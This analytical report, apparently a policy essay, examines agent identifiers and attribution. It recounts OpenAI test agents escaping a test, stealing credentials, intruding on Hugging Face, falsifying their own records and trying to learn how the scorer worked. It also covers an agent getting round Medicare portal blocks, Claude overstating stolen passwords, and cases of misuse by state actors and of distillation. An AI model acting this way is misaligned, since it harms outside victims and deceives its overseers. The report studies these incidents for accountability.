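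There is still no agreement on what counts as an instance. In McGuinness's breach, it is a running program, which may serve many customers at once, whereas *IDs for AI Systems* settled on a single user's session. An identifier for a running program could lead investigators to the right server without showing which customer's agent did the damage. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record a participant's complaint that people were using different words for the same thing. The minutes also mention 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months.

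### The accountability surface

Resolution also depends on how often an agent leaves a record. He et al. define the "accountability surface" as the set of actions for which an identity system keeps a verified record linking them to an identified agent. The system can produce no records, or one per session, call or message.

Suppose Dana's main agent opens one connection to a parts supplier, makes 30 requests over it and exchanges 200 messages with the supplier's sales agent. A session record shows only that her agent connected. If someone requested a confidential price list during the session, the record doesn't prove that her agent did. If the supplier records each request, it can identify which agent requested the list. If the agents also sign each message, the supplier can prove what Dana's agent offered to pay.

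Finer records increase linkability because the same identifier appears on all of them. The session record gives the supplier one dated entry, while thirty call records show what Dana looked at, in what order, and perhaps the price at which she gave up. If several suppliers pool such records, they can reconstruct her plans for the season. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another draft, would make it possible to reconstruct the full chain from what a user intended to what agents did. That would help an investigator, but it is close to Flanagan's worry about who might eventually be able to piece such information together.

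The choice also determines how quickly revocation takes effect. A service that checks the agent's credential at every call will reject a revoked agent at its next call, but a service that checks only at the start of a session may let the agent finish that session. The Chinese system uses a record per call at services that require accountability, but other services may accept calls without one. None of these records covers harm an agent does outside the protocol. He and colleagues wrote before the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026 and report no data from its use, so it is not yet known how well per-call records work at national scale.

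Shorter-lived identifiers reduce the loss of privacy. McGuinness advises platforms to limit an instance's life to the task or session it serves, so that no long history builds up under one identifier. NIST has asked industry whether agent identities should persist or be tied to specific tasks, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. But a service can't recognise a repeat offender whose identifier expires with each task. He et al. acknowledge a similar weakness in their system, where a platform can ban an agent but not the owner, who can then link a new one.

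### Three cases

A travel-booking agent can do most of its work without being identified precisely. While the agent compares fares, an airline might want to know that it is dealing with an agent, so that it can send prices in a machine-readable format. When the agent buys a ticket, the airline needs the traveller's name, as it would from a human customer, but the traveller may not be the agent's operator. The airline also wants to know that somebody authorised the purchase, and Flanagan notes that this doesn't necessarily require knowing who did.

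It is harder to say what happens when the agent goes over budget or buys something its user had ruled out. At a conference covered by Biometric Update, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that legal protection against agents' fraudulent purchases currently comes from credit card rules. Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove pointed out that a card is only weakly linked to an identity. That may matter for large purchases. For an ordinary fare, an agent label, proof of authority and the usual payment records are probably enough, since a refund can undo most of the damage. Putting travellers' names on every fare search would reveal their identities to each website their agents consulted, with hardly any gain in safety.

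When an agent orders synthetic DNA that could help somebody build a pathogen, the supplier has to decide whether to fill the order before it ships. A refund would not remedy the harm, and a pseudonym that a court can unmask a month later comes too late. The supplier therefore needs the customer's name in advance, with strong verification, and evidence that the customer may order for the laboratory named on the form. Eichholtzer found existing systems weak at proving that someone represents an organisation. Even in this case, the name doesn't have to be visible to every counterparty, because only the supplier needs it and the website where the agent compared prices does not.

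Linkability is mostly a drawback in the travel case, but it could improve safety when customers order DNA. Suppose a buyer divides a dangerous sequence among four suppliers so that each order looks harmless. Verifying the buyer's name would expose the plan only if the suppliers compared names. A pseudonym that was the same for every DNA supplier, but used only with them, would let them notice that one customer had placed all four orders without giving them a record of the customer's other business. The pseudonym would not reveal the plan if the buyer recruited four people to place the orders, however well the suppliers verified each name.

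When an agent is part of a swarm of short-lived sub-agents, both the operator and the individual instance need to be identifiable. Someone trying to stop the swarm needs to reach its provider or operator quickly. An investigator who wants to know how it started needs to distinguish the sub-agents, some of which may have existed for only seconds. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents set up an unauthorised communication channel and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR, cited in Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Knowing that the agents were OpenAI's is enough to determine whom to contact, but identifying one of the 1,200 takes about 10 more bits of information.

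The two designs would handle such a swarm differently. In the Chinese system, sub-agents that share their parent's connection software also share its key, so a trace would reach the owner but could not separate the 700 attackers from the other 500. Under McGuinness's draft, a sub-agent that needs its own token must present its own evidence, and the record still includes its parent, so an agent can't avoid identification by starting another. Both designs depend on agents presenting their own credentials, but the agents in the July attack found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with each other. When an agent uses a stolen credential, the log identifies the rightful holder instead of that agent.

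## Tracing an incident to its operator

When an agent harms an outsider, one organisation usually holds the evidence of what the agent did and another holds the evidence of who ran it, as the dealer and Dana's provider did in the earlier example. The victim sees the agent's actions on its own systems but not the account behind them. The provider sees the account, but it learns what the agent did elsewhere only from what the agent sends back to the model. Closing this evidence gap requires finding a detail that appears in both sets of records, such as a credential, a file name or a server's address.

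Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can compare records, and whoever then identifies the operator has to tell the others. An identifier on the agent's traffic can speed up the comparison, but it makes little difference when nobody is looking or when a company is slow to share what it knows. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how much each delay matters.

### What Hugging Face could see

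In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI systems find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Some of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They obtained credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed five customer datasets.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to the summary Schneier reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The early ones involved a machine that belonged to neither company, and the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

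Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on Thursday 16 July 2026, says only that the company detected the attack "earlier this week". By then the company had closed the route the attackers used, replaced the affected credentials and informed law enforcement. From a log of more than 17,000 events, it could tell that a swarm of AI agents had carried out the attack, apparently with software made for security research. It didn't know which model the agents used. They might have been running on a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, in which case the provider would have account records, or on an open-weight model with no restrictions, in which case perhaps nobody would.

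Hugging Face had identified the intruder only as an AI agent. It stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, so it didn't need attribution to protect its own systems.

Its log was also hard to read. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, says in a post for SANS, a security training organisation, that the agents' running commentary and pieces of test code were mixed in with the real evidence. The team couldn't reliably distinguish the test code from malicious software, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The team first tried using hosted AI models for help, but they refused to process the attack data, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

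While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from the outside machine they had used as a base. With these logs, it could match entries in its own records to the commands the agents had issued. Most victims have no access to the attacker's logs.

### What OpenAI found separately

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the attack, and its technical report of 26 August describes three. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. The responders rebuilt the system, and the cyber tests resumed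 two days later.

An identifier would not have helped at this stage, because OpenAI knew the agents were its own and had found the right test on 27 June. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood what the message board meant.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) Nobody at either company yet knew that the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

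Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They still had no reason to connect the activity to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's first public statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI did discover the agents on its own network, but six days after the last recorded action in Hugging Face's reconstruction.

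### How the two investigations met

The agents had stored files for their attacks in somebody else's account at an online storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from that account and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its attackers had taken them. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility the next day.

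The match came eleven days after the first recovered action. For most of that time, OpenAI didn't know it had anything to compare. Once OpenAI had found the credentials, comparing the records took less than a day. The comparison happened almost by accident, because OpenAI was asking for help with what it thought was a different problem.

The server name accidentally identified the provider. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found it or whether its staff recognised it as OpenAI's before the two companies spoke. If the agents' traffic had carried a signed label with OpenAI's name and a contact address, Hugging Face could have called as soon as it detected the intrusion, saving five to seven days. Hugging Face had already contained the attack, so OpenAI would have gained more from that call. OpenAI's agents were still active, and on 19 July they took administrator control of part of its research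 network.

However, the label might not have reached Hugging Face. The agents worked through other people's machines and accounts, so a label that OpenAI's network attached to outgoing traffic would have stopped at the first of those machines, and an investigator would have had to look for it in that machine's records. Hugging Face did recover logs from one of those machines, so a label could still have helped. It would only have needed to identify the provider, because OpenAI was also the operator and could find the right test itself.

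The people whose accounts the agents used were in a weaker position. On 28 July OpenAI said that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. OpenAI was notifying the services directly. A provider label in those services' logs could have helped clear the account holders of suspicion.

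### What METR added

Even after the agents were known to be OpenAI's, it was unclear which of them had taken part, and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) addressed both questions. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that about 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

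METR had to connect messages to agents afterward. To test how complete its data was, it picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

Reliable instance identifiers would have made this easier. Until early July, many of OpenAI's test agents shared one credential for the internal system on which they built the board, so a login there didn't show which agent was using it. The agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks. One that did much of the organising had a name beginning with PHASEONE, which the researchers took for a stage of a project until their third visit. The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times, so METR had to estimate when each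 action took place.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record to show one command when they had run another. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board but can't rule it out. An identifier wouldn't have solved this, since agents with that kind of access might also be able to change the identifiers in a log.

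METR had access to the agents' reasoning and found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI had both concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. Hugging Face could hardly have learned the agents' motive from its own logs, which recorded what they took but not why. The logs also could not have shown that the agents had been told to use only a specified vulnerability in the test software. A label naming OpenAI would have led Hugging Face to the right company without revealing whether anyone there had ordered the attack.

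METR's findings have limits. Its researchers relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. OpenAI supplied all the data and could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the report notes any important removals. METR didn't examine how OpenAI had discovered and investigated the incident, so the chronology from 16 to 20 July rests on the two companies' own accounts, which agree on the main points.

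### The Medicare portal and other incidents

The delay was much longer in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the restrictions and read non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that it accessed patients' records.

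The access took place on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing earlier tests for misbehaviour, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails released in the Australian parliament, says the review covered billions of runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the access (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). For about 54 of those days nobody had noticed the access, and for the other 30 OpenAI knew about it but hadn't told the agency.

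The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived. Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

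OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). It has since acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, published on 16 September, puts incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", under which it intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. This track may be a sensible way to avoid publicising a vulnerability before the victim has fixed it, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI took a month to tell the victim privately.

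An identifier would probably have made no difference here. Services Australia hadn't noticed the access, so it had no investigation to speed up, and nobody would have read a provider label in the server's log. The label could have helped if the portal had been set up to report a labelled agent to its provider after several blocked requests. Even then, somebody at OpenAI would have had to read and act on the report. Once OpenAI found the access in its own records, it knew who was responsible and whom to tell.

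OpenAI was also slow to disclose another incident. A swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. A provider label could help here even though the operator already knows what happened. If the wiki's administrators had noticed the agents, a label would have let them name OpenAI publicly without waiting for the company to disclose the incident.

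The table compares the dates and shows in brackets the number of days since the agent's first known action. A dash marks a missing date, though the company may have released it.

| Incident | Agent's actions | Discovery | Victim learned who was responsible | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By Hugging Face, 13–15 July (4–6); linked to OpenAI, 20 July (11) | 20 July (11) | Intrusion, 16 July (7); OpenAI's role, 21 July (12) |
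| Medicare portal | 18 June | By OpenAI, 11 August (54) | Email sent 10 September (84), read the next day | By 24 September (98) |
| German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | — | — | By 7 September |
| Anthropic's tests, three organisations | — | — | — | — |
| Google's test with Irregular | — | — | — | — |
| Meta's test with Irregular | — | — | — | — |

The missing dates would show whether the companies were slow to notice, match records or tell others. Without them, it is only possible to say when an identifier could have helped.

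If the agents in Anthropic's misconfigured tests connected directly rather than through other people's machines, a provider label would have arrived intact, and any of the three organisations that noticed the visit could have contacted Anthropic at once. The label would have saved no time if Anthropic found the activity before any of them did.

The Google and Meta incidents happened in tests run with Irregular, an AI security company. When an outside firm helps run a test, the model's developer and the account holder may be different companies. A victim given only the model's name could then contact Google or Meta while Irregular had the logs. For such tests, the identifier needs to lead to whoever is running the agents. It could be a visible company name or an openable pseudonym, but a pseudonym would take longer to resolve, and a company running a legitimate test has little reason to hide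 its name from a victim.

### Can ordinary investigation keep up?

The Hugging Face case can be read as evidence against agent identifiers. The agents carried no special identifiers, but two companies found the source of an extremely complicated attack within eleven days, using the kinds of credentials, server names and account records that security teams have used for years. The victim contained the attack before identifying its source. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's records were enough to identify both the agent and the victim. On this view, the money for an identity scheme would be better spent on monitoring and on rules about how quickly companies must notify victims.

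This objection is largely right for the incidents with known dates. Nearly all the delay came from noticing the incident and telling the victims, and identifiers do little to speed up either. A rule requiring OpenAI to notify victims within three days of discovery would have cut the 84-day delay in Australia by about 27 days.

Advocates of identifiers can reply that this kind of investigation won't scale to many incidents. OpenAI was a large company with good records and a reason to cooperate, and it was still investigating its own systems when Hugging Face had just published its disclosure. It also happened to find credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. A victim can't count on such luck if there are hundreds of intrusions and dozens of possible providers.

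Suppose that 200 organisations discover intrusions by agents in one month, and that any of 20 providers could be responsible for each. If every victim asks every provider, the providers receive 4,000 enquiries. At most 200 of these will reach the responsible provider, assuming that each intrusion involves only one. If a reliable label identified the provider, each victim would need to send only one enquiry, or 200 in total. A shared clearing house could spare victims from contacting every provider, but the providers would still have to search their records 4,000 times, perhaps for a distinctive string that the victim had planted.

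METR's review used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and still left gaps. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of an incident like this to take weeks or months. Most of the work in such an investigation goes into understanding why the agents misbehaved, which takes just as long when everyone knows whose agents they were. Identifiers for individual instances would have saved METR some of the work of matching messages to transcripts, but METR would still have had to read the transcripts.

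The scaling argument is therefore strongest for finding the right company, and it depends on a forecast of many more incidents in which the victim notices first. It also assumes the agents come from a provider that labels them. On 16 July, Hugging Face considered it possible that someone had run the attack with an open-weight model on rented machines. Had that been true, there might have been no company to call four days later to ask for the credentials to be replaced.

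## How AI providers attributed state and criminal misuse

OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Investigating a customer is harder because the provider has to work out who is behind an account that may carry a false name. Anthropic and OpenAI have published dozens of these customer investigations since 2025. Neither company had agent identifiers, so their analysts relied on registration details, network addresses and what users typed.

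### Two reports from 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. The attackers broke into a handful of the targets. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

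The operators had told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and only sustained activity triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

Anthropic could do all of this with its own records. Its claim about the Chinese state needs other evidence, but the full report gives none and presents the claim as fact, without a confidence level. The report also doesn't list the network addresses, domain names or file signatures that would let other companies search their own systems for the same attackers. The attackers mostly used freely available hacking tools, so the victims' machines may not have held much distinctive evidence either.

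A month earlier, Anthropic (2025) had described a cybercriminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort money from them. According to The Hacker News (2025), Claude analysed the stolen financial data to set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. A provider can ban an account once it knows the account belongs to a criminal, but police also need to know who the criminal is.

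### From one account to a sponsor

If monitoring software flags an account whose user has asked a model to scan a foreign ministry's email servers, an analyst can see the registration details, the IP addresses the user connected from and usually the prompts. The analyst first has to work out whether the account's owner is the person using it. Software connects to a model with an API key, which works much like a password, and criminals steal and sell these keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated the keys so that its traffic mixed with the owners' traffic, and an analyst who looked only at the account would have blamed someone whose key had been stolen.

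The analyst then looks for other accounts run by the same operator. These might share a payment card, a server, or a distinctive block of instructions that the operator pastes into every session. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to one Claude account because the sites ran on the same hosting deployment, and traced them to a French advertising agency. A shared VPN address is much weaker evidence, because a commercial VPN sends many strangers' traffic through one address.

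Resellers can also make many customers look like one user. Anthropic found that one account, which had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had used the relay to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Conversely, a provider could mistake one operator for several people. An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news.

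A cluster of accounts may match a group that other investigators already track. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The activity overlapped with groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had described publicly. A shared email address is strong evidence of a link as long as the same people controlled it throughout. Similar methods are weaker evidence, because anyone can download PentAGI, a framework for automated attacks, and unrelated groups that use it will behave alike. Anthropic says that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it.

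Attribution is usually weakest at the last step, from a group to its sponsor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that drafted emails to US officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consulting company. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Hong Kong, and mostly worked mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that the accounts, which it called "Silver Lining Playbook", likely originated in China. The characters are evidence against Hong Kong, but Singapore also uses them and shares mainland China's time zone, and neither the characters nor the hours show who employed the users.

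Users' statements about themselves can be better evidence, although people exaggerate. A group in Russia that was developing software for a swarm of attack drones claimed to be funded by the Ministry of Defence. Anthropic couldn't verify this and judged the group's members to be freelancers.

Uncertainty accumulates along the chain. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that a set of accounts belongs together. If it does, the analyst is 85% sure that the operator is a known group, and if that is also right, 75% sure that the group works for a particular government. The probability that all three inferences are correct is

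$$0.95 \times 0.85 \times 0.75 \approx 0.61$$

The chain would contain at least one error about four times in ten, even though each step looks reasonable.

### How far six investigations got

The table compares six cases. GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic's November 2025 report, Silver Lining Playbook comes from OpenAI, and the other four come from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

| Case and claim | Evidence described | Stated confidence | Level reached |
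|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002: spying on about 30 organisations | Methods and targets only | None | State |
| GTG-20006: spying on Ukrainian and other European governments | Russian language, an online handle, targets, methods | "Consistent with" public reporting | Known group |
| GTG-10007: hacking and a search for software flaws, from Changsha in China | University, course, internship, job interview | "Likely" for the location | Two individuals |
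| GTG-84002: influence campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Internal file naming its intended readers, funding of fake accounts | High | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
| GTG-14010: surveillance of Uyghurs in Syria and recruitment of informants | Chinese language, choice of targets, bids for government work | Low | Contractor for Chinese state security |
| Silver Lining Playbook: emails to US officials and analysts | Working hours, style of Chinese characters, VPN use | "Likely" | Country |

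The known group in the GTG-20006 case is Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian intelligence. "Consistent with" is a weak expression, because the same evidence could be consistent with other groups too. OpenAI used it in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) for fraudulent job applications that resembled North Korean schemes, while acknowledging that it couldn't determine the applicants' locations or nationalities.

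In the Changsha case, Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The group also ran 13 agents that collected material of interest to Chinese intelligence. Identifying the students did not settle whom they were working for. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but doesn't name a sponsor, and the students might have been working for an agency or building a portfolio for employers. According to Anthropic, the intrusions they carried out by hand were all against victims in China, which doesn't fit neatly with foreign espionage.

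In the UAE case, Anthropic has better evidence of a sponsor. Across hundreds of sessions, the user gave Claude the same file of standing instructions, which named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. The file isn't conclusive, because a consultant hoping to win a government client might write one too. Anthropic also found that the user had funded the network of about 300 social media accounts that spread the material.

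Much of the best evidence came from what users told the model. Three Iranian propaganda operations registered with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. OpenAI found that some users in a Cambodian fraud network gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A provider can't use this kind of evidence if it doesn't keep the conversations. One platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude used a service without data retention to hide their questions.

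An agent identifier would have added little for the provider, which could already tell its accounts apart. It might have helped providers share information about operators. Anthropic found a Kenyan political campaign after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, and a shared identifier could have made that match automatic. But an operator banned by one provider has a strong reason to get a new identifier before trying another.

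### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

Companies that copied Claude's abilities tested registration checks on a large scale. They used distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic doesn't allow competitors to distill Claude and doesn't offer Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, as Neowin's *Anthropic accuses China of 'industrial-scale' attempt to steal Claude's abilities* reports.

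Particle News reports that Anthropic based these attributions on matching IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and that it later strengthened its account verification. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Exposes 16M Query Theft Campaign by Chinese AI Labs* reports that request metadata connected several accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

The copying continued on a larger scale. By September, Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It published these figures for five of them, with a dash where it gave no number of accounts:

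| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | — |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 during a ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

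All these accounts had passed whatever sign-up checks applied. The networks behind them used disposable email addresses, virtual or stolen payment cards, and home internet connections that hid the users' real location. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to the second.

Some of the traffic was light, so volume alone might not give such accounts away. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. Spread evenly over 5,380 accounts, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, which an ordinary customer could easily send. Zhipu's use was much heavier, with 273 accounts averaging about 1,100 requests each per day over ten days.

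The published figures show that enough fraudulent accounts got through to support copying on an enormous scale, but not what share of fraudulent sign-ups the checks stopped. If 5,000 attempts succeeded, the checks would have stopped 99% of them if Anthropic turned away 500,000, but only half if it turned away 5,000.

It is also unclear whether stronger verification made a difference during the year. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) summarises a letter in which Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If the September count is comparable, more than 120 million of the exchanges it includes came after 5 June. But Anthropic may instead have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba by September.

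An agent identifier issued to one of these accounts would have led to a false name, which is a serious problem for the argument from tracing. Anthropic still identified the companies behind the accounts, with what it calls high confidence, from patterns in their traffic and prompts. But even a correct trace could lead only to the company and not to the person who made a request. One Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of one person's movements. The customer's requests reached Claude through a Moonshot account held in a false name, and the customer thought the answers came from Moonshot's own model.

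Stricter checks would make false accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Criminals have found ways around similar checks elsewhere. One Russian-speaking group automated identity verification at currency exchanges and online marketplaces. It also built lookalike sites that passed a victim's details to the real service. The victim completed a genuine identity check, and the group then took over the verified session.

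### How far outsiders can trust the reports

Readers of these reports mostly have to trust the provider. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic's September claims "cannot be verified". That criticism applies fully to the state attribution in the GTG-1002 report. The September report is easier to verify because, for many cases, it lists domains, addresses and accounts that other companies can check against their own logs. Companies can use these lists to confirm that an attack took place, but the lists may not show who ordered it.

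Providers have good reasons to withhold some evidence. Publishing how they linked a set of accounts would show future operators which mistakes to avoid, and naming people can harm them. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions in its biological cases because it doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. Providers could still let an independent reviewer examine the records in confidence.

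Some cases have outside support. The research project All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that exposed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and its reporting independently confirmed who was involved. Microsoft had already described the method that GTG-20006 used to infect hotel guests' devices in a July 2026 report, under the name CaptiveCrunch. That report supports Anthropic's description of the method, though a shared method doesn't prove who used it.

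Anthropic's commercial interest is hardest to discount in the distillation cases, where it is accusing competitors. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). OpenAI and Google have reported similar copying, but they compete with the same companies. Reports of misuse can also help sell a product. Anthropic recommended in its 2025 report that security teams use AI for defence, and it emphasised in its September 2026 report that its newest models barely appear in the cases.

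However, both reports contain admissions that reflect badly on Claude. In the GTG-1002 operation, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request to process a report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens for the police to control. These admissions make it less likely that Anthropic invented the cases, but they aren't evidence of who was behind them.

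Threat reports are also limited to operations that the provider detected. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, all of them found by its automated safeguards or investigators. The September report is even more selective, covering the cases that the company considers most notable and novel.

Uneven detection can make careful operators seem rarer than they are. Suppose that 1,000 operators misuse a model, 800 of them careless and 200 careful. If the provider detects half of the careless operators and 5% of the careful ones, it finds 400 careless operators and 10 careful ones. Careful operators then make up 20% of the total but only about 2% of the known cases. Someone who read only about the known cases would wrongly conclude that attackers usually make mistakes that expose them.

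Published successes can't show how often attribution works. Estimating that would require a provider to publish how many serious cases it investigated in a given period and how many it traced only as far as an account, a cluster, a group or a person. The provider could also hire testers to open accounts under false identities and imitate attacks harmlessly, then record how far its analysts traced them. These tests would include careful operators, whom the published cases probably underrepresent. The results would also bear on whether the prospect of being traced deters anyone.

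### When the attacker runs the model

When an attacker runs an open-weight model on machines they control, no AI provider can keep records, refuse a request or ban the user. Investigators still have the victim's logs, the servers and domains used in the attack, and any payments. If the attacker rents the machines, the company that owns them has a customer record, though it may not know what the customer is running.

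Investigators mainly lose early warning when an operation uses a local model. Anthropic says it can often see an influence operation while people are still planning it and writing the material, before any of it reaches social media. Without that access, the first evidence may be the finished posts.

Several operators already combine hosted and local models. OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models. OpenAI learned about this only because the user returned for editing help.

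A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account. This ended Claude's help with software design but didn't affect the finished system, which runs on local models.

Distillation could make attacks using local models more common. Alibaba and DeepSeek have released many of their models as open weights, so abilities copied from Claude may end up in models that anyone can run privately. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards don't carry over to such copies. An attacker who uses only local models never appears in a provider's records, so threat reports can't show how many such attackers there are.

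## Deterrence by traceability and its limits

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July attack a week after it ended. A trace that late can't undo the harm, but it might deter others from trying the same thing if they expect to be traced too. Much of the argument for tracing depends on this deterrence.

### The standard model

The standard model of deterrence dates from 1968 and appeared again six years later in a collection, as Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). Gary Becker, an economist, assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to get more out of it than they would from spending their time and money on something else. The expected value of the offence is

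$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y)$$

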